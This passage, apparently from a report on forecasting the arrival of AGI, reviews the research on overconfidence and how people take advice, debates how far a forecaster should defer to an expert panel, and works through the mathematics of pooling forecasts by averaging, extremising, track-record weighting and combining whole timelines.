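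The first two often go in opposite directions. Suppose everyone expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is hard and they all get 2. A student has some sense of how badly it went, so she guesses 3.5 for herself. She knows less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to her original expectation, at 4. She has overestimated her own score and still thinks she did worse than average. On easy quizzes both errors reverse. Forecasting AGI is very hard, so a forecaster may well not think she is better at it than others.

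Overprecision, which here means being too sure of one's dates, is the fault that matters most for timelines. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer, fewer than half of the ranges contain it. Moore and Healy note that some ways of asking reduce the problem, but none makes people's ranges too wide. A government that receives a range of 2029 to 2035 for advanced AI may prepare for those years and neglect the chance that it arrives in 2027 or 2045.

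Overprecision can also make people give too little weight to each other's estimates, even if they aren't vain. Suppose Ines and a colleague are equally accurate. She judges his typical error correctly but thinks her own is two-thirds as large as it is. The best weights are inversely proportional to squared error, so she will give her own estimate 2.25 times as much weight as his, or 69% of the total.

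### How people use advice

The standard experiment has three steps. A person makes an estimate, sees someone else's estimate of the same quantity and then makes a final one. In the first study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, undergraduates dated 15 historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea scrolls, and earned a small bonus for each answer that was more accurate than average. Researchers then calculate

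weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives the example of a student who dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and then sees an adviser's guess of 1830. If he settles on 1885, he has moved 20 of the 75 years, a weight of 0.27. That was also the average weight in Yaniv's first study, where 28 of the 30 students gave advice less than half the weight, although it came from students like themselves. (Averaging the two guesses would have given 1867 or 1868, and the canal opened in 1869.)

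Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 data sets covering 17,296 people and found a somewhat higher average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be lower, because they also found signs that studies with low weights are less likely to be published. People moved 48% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was good, and 32% when the description suggested it was poor.

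People who knew nothing about the adviser's quality moved 55% of the way towards the advice on subjective or uncertain quantities, such as stock forecasts, but only 35% on questions with one definite answer. This is mildly encouraging for AI timelines. But Yaniv found that people discounted advice more when they knew more about the subject and when the advice was further from their own opinion. Ines is an expert who disagrees with the panel by twenty years, so both findings suggest she will hardly move. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed an experiment on distances between European capitals and found that people also discounted advice very close to their own estimate.

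People don't always favour their own opinion. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) studied 49 contestants on a Norwegian television show who could win up to about $10,000 by guessing such things as how far a cow walks in a day. They gave advice an average weight of 0.58, more than they gave their own estimates. They may have relied on advice more than people do in the laboratory because they had asked for it, because the questions were very hard, or because they would have been ignoring their families on national television. But the researchers found no sign that contestants gave more weight to the average answer of viewers in their home town, probably hundreds or thousands of people, than to the opinion of two or three relatives.

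The thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that half may not be the right weight in every experiment, since the adviser may know more or less than the person she advises. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) avoids this problem with a task in which people estimate a true value from several imperfect measurements. The experimenters can give the adviser and the person she advises the same number of measurements, which makes the best weight 50%. German and Chinese participants both used advice too little, though the Chinese participants used it more because they averaged more often.

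Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. This fits his finding that people who know more discount more. Another explanation is that people think they are better judges than others. In experiments that compared the two explanations, neither accounted for the whole effect. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* suggests a third, that people evolved to be wary of advice because others may want to mislead them. Another chapter of the same thesis, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues that participants bring habits from a world where trusting too much can do serious harm. Discounting might therefore be sensible in general, but Ines has no particular reason to think the panel is trying to mislead her.

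### What it costs

Suppose Ines and a colleague make independent, unbiased estimates with the same expected squared error, σ². If she gives her own estimate a weight of w, the combined estimate has an expected squared error of

(w² + (1 − w)²)σ²

With equal weights, the expected squared error is 0.5σ². If she gives her own estimate 70% of the weight, it is 0.49σ² + 0.09σ² = 0.58σ², which is 16% higher. The same habit increases the error much more if the advice comes from a group. The average of four equally good, independent colleagues has an expected squared error of σ²/4, so her own estimate should get 20% of the weight.

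| Weight on her own estimate | Extra squared error with one adviser | Extra squared error with four advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 56% |
| 61% (the meta-analysis average) | 5% | 105% |
| 70% | 16% | 156% |
| 100% | 100% | 400% |

When people weigh a group's opinion, they don't adjust nearly enough for its size. Mannes (2009), in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, found that people gave groups more weight than individuals, but didn't increase that weight in proportion to the group's size. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, showed people two, four or eight opinions and found that they largely disregarded those far from their own.

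Many people who get advice from a single adviser don't blend the two estimates at all, which the average weight of 0.39 obscures. In four experiments published by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick in 2009, people picked one estimate outright nearly half the time and averaged the two about a fifth of the time. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, looked at more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies and found that compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised. Someone who ignores advice 61% of the time and adopts it outright the other 39% also has an average weight of 0.39. If he can't tell which estimate is better, his expected squared error is σ², twice what he would get by averaging. If he gave the advice a weight of 0.39 every time, his expected squared error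 would be only 5% more than averaging.

Soll and Larrick conclude that people should usually average their opinions unless one person is much more accurate and they can tell which one. If Ines's expected squared error is a, her colleague's is b, and their errors are independent, their average has an expected squared error of (a + b)/4. This is lower than a whenever b is less than 3a, so Ines gains by averaging even with a colleague whose expected squared error is twice hers. Averaging helps less if they share a bias. If AGI arrives in 2027, Ines's forecast of 2030 and the panel's forecast of 2050 would both be too late, and moving towards the panel would have made her forecast worse.

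### How far should Ines move?

The most formal argument for people moving their estimates toward each other's comes from the mathematician Robert Aumann. In 1976 he proved that two people who start from the same prior probabilities and update them correctly can't knowingly disagree about a probability. "Knowingly" means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

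Suppose two forecasters both start at 50% and then see different, independent pieces of evidence. Each piece is four times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't, so each forecaster says 80%. When they hear each other's answers, each can infer that the other has seen a different piece of evidence, equally strong. Both move to odds of 16:1, or 94%, which is higher than either of their first answers.

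Aumann's theorem therefore doesn't require Ines to move her forecast halfway to the panel's. It doesn't strictly apply to her, because the panelists haven't heard her forecast and may have started from different priors. But it still gives her reason to ask what, if anything, she knows that they don't.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that few people have a good answer to such questions. They think typical disagreements persist partly because each side assumes it reasons better than the other, an assumption both sides would criticise in anyone else. Ines can test herself by imagining a colleague who says 2070 and dismisses the panel as carried away by hype. If his reasons for trusting himself are no better than hers, she can't consistently tell him to listen to the panel while she ignores it.

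The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen defend the equal-weight view, which applies even to people who aren't ideal reasoners. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither should be more confident in their own answer than in the other's. Neither can conclude that the other is less reliable today just because they disagree, since that would assume their own sum was right.

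If Ines forecasts 2030, LEAP's 339 experts forecast 2050 on average, and she regards each of them as her equal, she should move to within about three weeks of 2050. If she counts the whole panel as one equal, she should move to 2040. The right weight depends on how strongly the panelists' errors correlate with each other and with hers. If the correlation between any two panelists' errors is 0.3 and her errors are independent of theirs, her estimate should get about 23% of the weight, which gives 2045. But if her errors are as correlated with theirs as theirs are with each other, her estimate should get the same weight as each panelist's, which is 1/340.

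Elga allows an exception for people who disagree about many connected questions, because they may have little reason to consider each other equals. Ines probably also disagrees with many panelists about what benchmarks show and how quickly companies can build data centres. This could excuse her from deferring, but it would equally excuse the colleague who says 2070.

Gregory Lewis applied these ideas in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, arguing that people should generally adopt the consensus of the relevant experts and count their own view as just one more opinion. On his view, Ines could keep arguing for 2030 but should plan for a date close to 2050. Choosing the experts would be difficult. The AI Impacts respondents gave 2042 for a similar milestone, and the AI Futures Project expects automated AI research much sooner, so Ines could reach almost any date she wanted by choosing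 which respectable group to defer to.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view ignores the evidence people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person correctly says 20%, and an equally capable one misreads the evidence and says 80%. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, although one of them made no mistake. Under Kelly's total-evidence view, both should consider the original evidence as well as their disagreement, so the person who read it correctly may be entitled to move less. Kelly accepts that if many people independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement can outweigh the original evidence.

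This seems right about what the evidence supports, but it is hard for Ines to use because she would feel equally sure of 2030 if she had misread the evidence. Her case is stronger if she has seen something the panelists haven't, such as results from an unreleased model. Elga and Christensen could then agree with her, because the panelists would no longer be her equals on this question.

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether the people we might defer to have an incentive to be right. He thinks it is hard to outguess the price of a widely traded share, because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. But he thinks outsiders could reasonably conclude that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was too tight, since its officials wouldn't personally gain from a better one. By this standard, the panel doesn't deserve much deference, because its members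 lose little if they are wrong about 2050 and nobody can make money by correcting their median. These weak incentives mean the panel could easily be wrong, but they don't show that AGI will come earlier than it predicts, and Ines's incentives to get the date right are hardly better.

She should probably move most of the way to the panel's median, to around 2045, unless she can name important information that the panel lacks. Among hundreds of researchers, a few will be twenty years below the median through error alone, and they will feel as sure as she does. The best reason not to move all the way is that experts and superforecasters have both been too cautious on several AI benchmarks, and averaging more of their forecasts can't remove an error they share.

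### When everyone defers

Deferring to others can improve an individual's forecast while making the group's forecast worse. Suppose a famous forecaster says 2030 and nine others privately think 2050. If the nine each move halfway towards her forecast before publishing, the ten forecasts average 2039, while their original opinions average 2048. The famous forecaster's opinion now has 55% of the weight instead of 10%. The group also seems to agree more, because the gap has shrunk from 20 years to ten. A newcomer who sees nine forecasts of 2040 may then move towards them, which counts the famous forecaster's opinion again.

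*Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) argues that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict and put some trust in agreement even when the opinions depend on each other. They can therefore end up more confident in less accurate judgements. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2021) found that without feedback, people misjudge which advisers to trust if the advisers' errors are correlated. AGI forecasters are in this position because they read the same news and no outcome can yet show which of them was right.

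Good advice can do harm when it agrees with what people already think. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) found that when a high-quality adviser largely agreed with people, they barely changed their best guesses but became more confident. Most people are already too confident, so this can make the ranges they give around those guesses even worse.

A forecaster can avoid double counting by recording two numbers. Her independent impression is what she would believe if she gave no weight to the mere fact that other people disagree. Her all-things-considered view gives weight to that disagreement. Lewis draws much the same distinction, between how things look by one's own lights and what one believes after considering everyone's opinion. Ines might report 2030 as her impression and 2045 as her all-things-considered view. Whoever pools the forecasts should use her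 impression, and Ines should use her all-things-considered view for her own plans.

If a panelist convinces a forecaster that chip production will hold AI back, she should change both her own impression and the estimate that takes other people's opinions into account, because she has learned a new argument. If she learns only that his forecast is 2050, she should change just the second number. Nobody's impression is completely independent, since people pick up assumptions from colleagues without noticing. But if a survey doesn't specify which number to give, the answers will probably be a mixture of the two, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

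### Procedures that help

The simplest procedure is for everyone to write down an estimate before any discussion, as people do in Delphi and IDEA. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues as evidence that a crowd's average becomes less accurate when its members influence each other. The group can be small, since Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) found in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* that averaging the probabilities of as few as two to six people can bring a substantial improvement.

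One drawback of writing down an estimate is that people cling to an opinion once they have one. Cognition and Culture discusses a "blindfold" experiment in which some participants saw other people's estimates of a food's calories without knowing what the food was. They couldn't form an opinion of their own, and their final answers were more accurate than those of people who could. It therefore makes sense to collect private estimates but have someone else, or a fixed rule, combine them.

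A forecaster working alone can consider why their forecast might be wrong. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people's confidence became more realistic when they wrote down reasons their answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote down reasons in its favour. Charles Lord and colleagues later found that asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. Ines could imagine that it is 2045 and AGI still hasn't arrived, then write down the most likely reasons.

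Ines can also make a second estimate and average it with her first. This works poorly if she just answers again immediately, because she will stay close to her first answer. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler got better results by waiting before asking people again, and other psychologists did so by telling people to assume their first answer was wrong. With either method, averaging two estimates from the same person helps about half as much as averaging estimates from two people. If Ines first says 2030, then lists her reasons for doubt a month later and says 2038, her combined estimate is 2034.

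A forecaster whose ranges are too narrow can use her past misses to correct them. Suppose she has given 80% ranges for 20 quantities and only ten contained the answer. If her errors follow a bell curve, the ranges needed to be about 1.9 times as wide. At the end of 2026, her median for AGI is four years away, and her 80% range runs from two to eight years away, or 2028 to 2034. Each end of that range is a factor of two from the median. Widening the range 1.9 times on a logarithmic scale raises that factor to 2^1.9, or about 3.7, so the new range runs from 2027 to 2041.

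The 20 quantities should come from many fields, because errors on AI questions are correlated. Using past errors to correct forecasts worked for the Good Judgment Project's market prices, although those prices had been too cautious rather than too confident. Changing the question can also help. Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge found that people were less overprecise when they had to give a probability to every interval of possible answers, including intervals they would otherwise have ignored.

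Finally, Ines can set a default weight for other people's views before she sees them. She might choose 50% for one equally informed colleague, 80% for the average of four, and 75% for a large panel whose members share many errors. She should also decide in advance what would justify an exception, such as unpublished test results or a clearly better record on resolved questions. The evidence for this is indirect. Averaging her estimate with another person's beats using hers alone unless the other person's squared error is more than three times hers, so a rough default should usually do better than trusting herself. The default also stops her from choosing the weight after seeing whether the panel agrees with her. She should record her exceptions, because if she makes one nearly every time, the default isn't correcting anything.

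## The mathematics of combining forecasts

The simplest way to combine several forecasters' independent impressions into a single probability is to average them. Other methods correct for weaknesses of the average, but each depends on assumptions about what the forecasters know.

### Why averaging works

Suppose five forecasters give AGI a 2%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 60% chance of arriving within ten years. Their mean is 27.4%. If pᵢ is one forecaster's probability, p̄ is the mean and y is the outcome (1 or 0), then

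(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts. If AGI arrives, the five forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.571, and their mean forecast has a score of 0.527. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.119 and 0.075. Averaging lowers the score by 0.044 in both cases, which is the variance of the five forecasts.

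This guarantees only that the mean beats a typical member of the group. If AGI doesn't arrive, the forecaster who said 2% does much better than the mean, but nobody can know in advance that she will.

Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose each forecaster's expected squared error is σ² and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. If nobody is biased, the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of

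σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ at 0.3, five people bring the error down to 0.44σ² and 100 people to 0.31σ², but no crowd can get it below 0.3σ².

The gain can still be large. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. If individual accuracy followed a bell curve, the median forecast would be more accurate than about 84% of participants.

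### Five forecasts and four rules

The mean and the median are the most familiar ways to pool forecasts. A third is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability into odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives the same answer. To extremise the result, she multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1, here 1.5, which moves the probability away from 50%.

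| Rule | Pooled probability | Log penalty if AGI arrives | Log penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27.4% | 1.29 | 0.32 |
| Median | 25% | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 19.2% | 1.65 | 0.21 |
| The same, extremised by 1.5 | 10.4% | 2.27 | 0.11 |

The choice of rule changes the answer by a factor of more than two. The extremised figure has a better expected log score than the mean only if the event's true probability is below about 18%.

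The mean is a good default for an analyst who knows nothing about how the forecasters' information overlaps. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) compare pooling rules by their worst-case performance. They assume, roughly, that each additional expert adds less new information than the one before. With five experts, picking one at random guarantees 20% of the improvement over the base rate that someone with all five experts' knowledge could achieve. Averaging all five forecasts guarantees at least 34%, and no rule that uses only the five forecasts can guarantee more than 36%.

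The median is the safest choice when some answers may be careless. If the lowest forecast had been 0.01% instead of 2%, the median would stay at 25% and the mean would barely move, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 19.2% to 7.6%. A single answer of 0% would make it zero, whatever the other forecasters said.

Carelessness also distorts the mean when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose ten people all believe 1%, but one of them mistakenly enters 40%. The mean is 4.9%, the geometric mean of odds is 1.5% and the median is 1%. An answer of 1% can be wrong by much more upwards than downwards, so random errors push the mean towards 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give this as the first of their *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, and note that this distortion doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the average of log-odds.

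The geometric mean of odds makes most sense when forecasters have thought carefully about small probabilities. A forecast of 0.01% instead of 1% is then a strong claim based on evidence, and it should move the pooled forecast. In a large survey, where some people type 0.01% to mean "very unlikely", the geometric mean gives those people far too much influence.

### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

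*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. The average tends to be underconfident, meaning too close to 50%.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example that helps to explain why. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it twice, and each of two forecasters sees a different flip. A forecaster who sees heads should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed, and one who sees tails should give a 0% chance, which makes both forecasters perfectly calibrated.

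Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and two forecasters each see a different flip before estimating the probability that it is two-headed. If both see heads, their average is 67%, but the correct answer is 80%, because a fair coin lands on heads twice in a row only a quarter of the time. If one sees heads and the other tails, their average is 33%, although the coin can't be two-headed. Averaging gives the wrong answer in both cases because it doesn't add up the two pieces of evidence.

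If both forecasters had watched the same flip, however, 67% would be correct. Their forecasts would be the same as when they saw different flips, so an analyst can't choose between 67% and 80% without knowing what each forecaster saw.

With more data about the forecasters, an analyst can sometimes work out the right way to combine their forecasts. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, consider three equally likely situations. One calibrated expert can't tell the first two apart, and says 30% in both and 70% in the third. Another says 10% in the first and 60% in the last two, which she can't tell apart. The first expert's 30% must be the average over the first two situations, and the probability in the first is 10%, so it must be 50% in the second. An analyst who knows which situation she is in can therefore say 10%, 50% or 70%, while averaging the experts would give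 20%, 45% or 65%. A hospital with years of doctors' judgements might have enough data for this, but nobody has comparable records for AGI.

### How far to extremise

Extremising tries to recover the evidence that averaging leaves out. If all the forecasters started from the same prior probability and then saw entirely separate evidence, the correct formula is

pooled log-odds = prior log-odds + a × (average log-odds − prior log-odds)

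where the factor a is the number of forecasters. In the coin example, the prior is 50% and a is 2, which gives 80%. If the forecasters all saw the same evidence, a should be 1, which leaves the average unchanged.

Real cases lie in between. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model forecasters who each see part of a common pool of information. If each of n calibrated forecasters sees only a small part of the pool, and any two share a fraction λ of what they see, the ideal extremising factor is typically about n / (1 + (n − 1)λ), on a scale much like log-odds. For five forecasters, this gives a factor of 5 with no overlap, 1.7 with 50% overlap and 1.1 with 90%. Satopää and colleagues expect groups of diverse, knowledgeable people to need more extremising than groups who work closely together.

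Extremising has worked well on geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project estimated the best factors from earlier seasons of its tournament, and Atanasov and colleagues report that these were 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cites a 2014 study by Satopää and others that also found a benefit, but warns that the factor is a free parameter. An analyst can easily pick a value that fits past questions by luck.

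An extremising factor estimated for one combining rule also shouldn't be used with another. The project's main method extremised the mean. Extremising the mean of the five AGI forecasts by a factor of 1.5 gives 18.8%, almost the same as their geometric mean of odds without extremising. An analyst who extremises the geometric mean of odds by 1.5 therefore makes a much larger correction than the project did.

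The choice of prior matters even more than the factor. The usual method pushes forecasts away from 50%, which makes sense only if the forecasters would have said 50% without any evidence. In the section on asking experts, Laplace's rule gave a 12% chance of AGI within ten years when counting from 1956, and 40% when counting from 2012. With a factor of 1.5, the five forecasts pool to 24% if the prior is 12%, and to 12% if the prior is 40%. With the 12% prior, the forecasters' evidence has on average raised the probability of AGI, so extremising should raise it further.

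Neyman and Roughgarden also recommend moving the average away from the prior. With five experts, an analyst who knows the prior can raise the guaranteed improvement from 34% to 41% this way. In their analysis, the best factor by which to multiply the average's distance from the prior approaches √3, or about 1.7, as the number of experts grows. Satopää and Ungar (2015) make a similar recommendation for forecasts of quantities. These results are of limited use for forecasting AGI because forecasters disagree about the prior almost as much as about the answer.

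### When everyone shares an error

Extremising makes a forecast worse if the forecasters agree because they share a mistake. The XPT superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold in 2025, which it did. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would have cut their forecast to 0.4% and raised their log penalty from 3.8 to 5.6. It would have cut the experts' forecast from 8.6% to 2.8%. Both groups also gave the actual outcomes of the other three AI questions less than a 50% chance, so extremising would have made those forecasts worse too.

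Four related outcomes are too few to prove that extremising is a bad idea for AI questions in general, but extremising assumes that forecasters have separate evidence, and AGI forecasters share most of theirs. When 100 of them say 10%, an analyst learns much less than she would from 100 separate pieces of evidence. The overlap may be smaller for near-term questions. If one forecaster knows about a company's chip orders and another knows about its hiring, an analyst could reasonably extremise their forecasts of its next model.

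Sometimes an analyst should move the average closer to the prior instead, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls anti-extremising. This makes sense when the forecasters are overconfident and use much the same information. For AGI, it seems best to use an extremising factor of 1 unless another has worked better over several years of resolved AI questions.

### Weighting by track record

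An analyst can also give more weight to some forecasters than to others. Atanasov and colleagues report that in the fourth season of the Good Judgment Project, the most accurate forecaster in the ordinary teams got about 16 times the weight of the median one. Among superforecasters, the ratio was about 13. The project gave smaller increases in weight for frequent updating, time spent on the site, and higher scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge.

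The pooled forecasts of superforecasters and ordinary teams were about equally well calibrated, and the superforecasters' whole advantage came from better discrimination. Giving more weight to people who discriminate well can help tell apart two questions that would otherwise have the same pooled probability. Extremising can't do this because it moves all forecasts by the same rule.

The project also discarded old forecasts. Its algorithm used only the most recent 20% of forecasts in the ordinary teams, and 73% in the superforecaster teams when it averaged probabilities. The difference probably arose because superforecasters kept their forecasts more up to date. Analysts combining forecasts of AI timelines should likewise give less weight to answers that predate the latest models. This matters less for panels such as LEAP, where everyone answers within the same few weeks.

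The Good Judgment Project could set its weights using 346 resolved questions. An AI forecaster's record may be worth only about three independent questions (see the section on scoring). Suppose true differences in skill between forecasters are typically about 0.02 Brier points, and the difference on any one question varies by about 0.1. After N independent questions, the best estimate of a forecaster's true lead is her measured lead multiplied by

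0.02² / (0.02² + 0.1²/N)

With 346 questions, the analyst should treat 93% of a forecaster's observed lead as real. With three questions, the share falls to about 11%, so a forecaster who appears 0.05 better than her colleagues is probably only about 0.005 better, which would justify almost no extra weight.

Cooke's method has the same problem. Suppose Emil, the overconfident expert from the section on asking experts, earns 2.5 times Dana's score for narrow ranges. If their 20 test questions are independent, he still gets almost none of the weight. If the questions are so correlated that they count as only three independent ones, his calibration score is about 0.4 and hers is almost 1, so he gets about half the weight. With so little evidence about calibration, the method mostly rewards narrow ranges, so equal weights are safer.

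### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method that can find knowledgeable people without needing their track records. Each person answers a yes-or-no question and also predicts what percentage of the group will say yes. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people chose the other one.

Suppose we ask AI researchers whether any company has secretly trained a model that passes a certain test. Before hearing any rumours, they all think there is a 30% chance that one has. If such a model exists, 40% of them will have heard a convincing rumour, and if it doesn't, 10% will have heard a false one. They all know these figures.

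Researchers who have heard a rumour put the probability that the model exists at 63% and answer yes, while the others put it at 22% and answer no. Those who have heard the rumour predict that 29% of researchers will say yes, and the others predict 17%. If the model exists, 40% say yes, well above the average prediction of 22%, so the method correctly picks yes. If it doesn't exist, only 10% say yes, below the average prediction of 18%, so the method correctly picks no. A majority vote would pick no in both cases.

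The method works because nobody is sure which situation they are in. Everyone's prediction is a weighted average of 40% and 10%, so the true answer is always more popular than people predicted.

The method is much less suitable for predicting whether AGI will arrive by 2040. Nobody has inside knowledge of the answer, and nobody knows what percentage of researchers would say yes in a world where AGI is on its way. If a wave of excitement makes "yes" unexpectedly popular, the result will wrongly count that excitement as hidden knowledge. The method is better suited to questions about the present, such as what unreleased models can already do, if the people who know are willing to answer honestly.

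### Pooling whole timelines

Analysts commonly combine timelines either by averaging the forecasters' probabilities for each year or by averaging the dates at which their forecasts reach a given probability, such as 50% (the median). The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose Karin's median for AGI is the end of 2031 and Lars's is the end of 2061. Both timelines are lognormal distributions that start at the end of 2026 and have a standard deviation of 0.8 in natural logarithms.

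| Arrival by the end of | Karin | Lars | Averaging probabilities | Averaging dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 39% | 0.3% | 20% | 2% |
| 2035 | 77% | 4% | 41% | 16% |
| 2040 | 90% | 13% | 51% | 33% |
| 2050 | 98% | 32% | 65% | 59% |
| 2060 | 99% | 49% | 74% | 75% |
| 2080 | 100% | 71% | 85% | 89% |

Averaging the dates gives a median of 2046 and a 2% chance of AGI by 2030. An official who saw only that curve might do nothing to prepare for 2030, although one of her two advisers thinks there is a 39% chance of AGI by then. If she trusts them equally, her probability should be about 20%, the average of their probabilities. Averaging probabilities gives a wider curve because it keeps the disagreement between the forecasters, which averaging dates mostly removes. That disagreement accounted for about half of the total uncertainty in LEAP's forecasts.

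Averaging probabilities also works when a forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive. If Lars put a 30% chance on it never arriving, his probability of AGI would never reach 80%, and an analyst averaging dates would have no 80% date from him to combine with Karin's.

Another advantage of averaging probabilities is that the averages for separate periods sum to the average for the whole period. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving by 2030 and another 2% for 2031 to 2040, while a second forecaster gives 30% for each period. Averaging gives 16% for each period and 32% for the whole. The geometric mean of odds gives 8.6% for each period, which sums to 17%, but it gives 20% when applied to the forecasts for the whole period. Neyman and Roughgarden cite a proof that averaging is the only rule that keeps a unanimous forecast unchanged and makes the pooled probability of an event depend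 only on the probabilities people gave to that event.

Averaging forecasters' probabilities may make the pooled timeline too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that this happens when the individual forecasts already have the right width. According to *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014), this underconfidence grows as the means of the individual forecasts move further apart. The paper proposes trimming outlying forecasts. This would be risky for AI, because some of the most bullish forecasters have recently been the most accurate.

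The extra width is probably an advantage for AI timelines, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan think this narrowness helps explain why averaging probabilities works so well in practice. If Karin and Lars are both too sure of their dates, the pooled curve may be closer to the right width than either of theirs.

Statisticians can correct the width if they have enough past results. In the beta-transformed pool, they pass the averaged probability for each date through a curve with two parameters, α and β. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) discusses this method for forecasts of when something will happen. With both parameters at 2, the pooled chance of AGI by 2030 would fall from 20% to 10%, and the chance by 2080 would rise from 85% to 94%. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes a Bayesian extension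 that did much better than plain averaging in simulations and on real data. Meteorologists can estimate the parameters from earlier forecasts, but no forecast of AGI has resolved. Until some have, analysts have little reason to change the plain average, which is what the method gives when both parameters are 1.

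## Combining experts, skilled forecasters and the public

Pooling is harder when the forecasts come from groups that differ in skill, such as LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public. An analyst who only wants an accurate number should often give the public little weight or none. But the public will live with the results of AI, so they have a claim to be heard however well they forecast.

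### Forecasts and values

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require a costly safeguard that would prevent a certain kind of AI accident. The safeguard is worth having if

probability of the accident × harm done by the accident > cost of the safeguard

The probability of the accident is a forecast, and comparing many such forecasts with the outcomes will show who forecasts well. How bad the accident would be compared with the cost of the safeguard is mostly a value judgement. A company director may think it ten times as bad, so he wants the safeguard only if the probability is above 10%. Someone who lives next to the chemical plant that the AI controls may think it 50 times as bad, which lowers her threshold to 2%. If both put the probability at 5%, she wants the safeguard and he doesn't.

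A single pooled number can't represent both forecasts and values because they call for different weights. A good track record is a reason to give someone's forecast more weight, but not to give that person more say in how much risk other people should bear. If the analyst leaves the public out of the pool because it forecasts badly, and the government then applies the director's threshold, the resident loses her say on the risk too. If the analyst weights everyone equally out of fairness, the forecast gets worse, which doesn't help the resident either. Mixing the two also tempts people to misreport. A resident who knows that the government acts only above 10% has a reason to say 30% when she believes 5%.

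The two purposes need different samples. The analyst wants the most accurate people she can find for forecasts, but people who resemble the population for values. LEAP's public sample is a compromise. It has about 1,400 people, most of whom had already put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies. Murphy and colleagues weight the sample's answers to match the US population on age, income, party and other traits, but people who enjoy long online studies may still have unusual views on technology, which this weighting can't correct.

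### When a weaker group improves the forecast

Suppose the stronger group has a typical error of s₁ and the weaker group a typical error of s₂, where the typical error is the square root of the expected squared error. The correlation between their errors is r, and neither group is biased. If the weaker group gets a weight of w, the pooled forecast has an expected squared error of

(1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)r·s₁s₂

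With w at zero, this is just s₁². Giving the weaker group a very small weight changes it by about 2w(r·s₁s₂ − s₁²), which is a reduction only if

r < s₁ / s₂

So the weaker group helps only if the correlation is below the ratio of the stronger group's error to its own. If it is, the best weight for the weaker group is

(s₁² − r·s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)

Suppose the experts' typical error is 1 and the public's is 1.5. The correlation then has to be below 1/1.5, or 0.67.

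| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the public | Typical error with that weight | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.16 |

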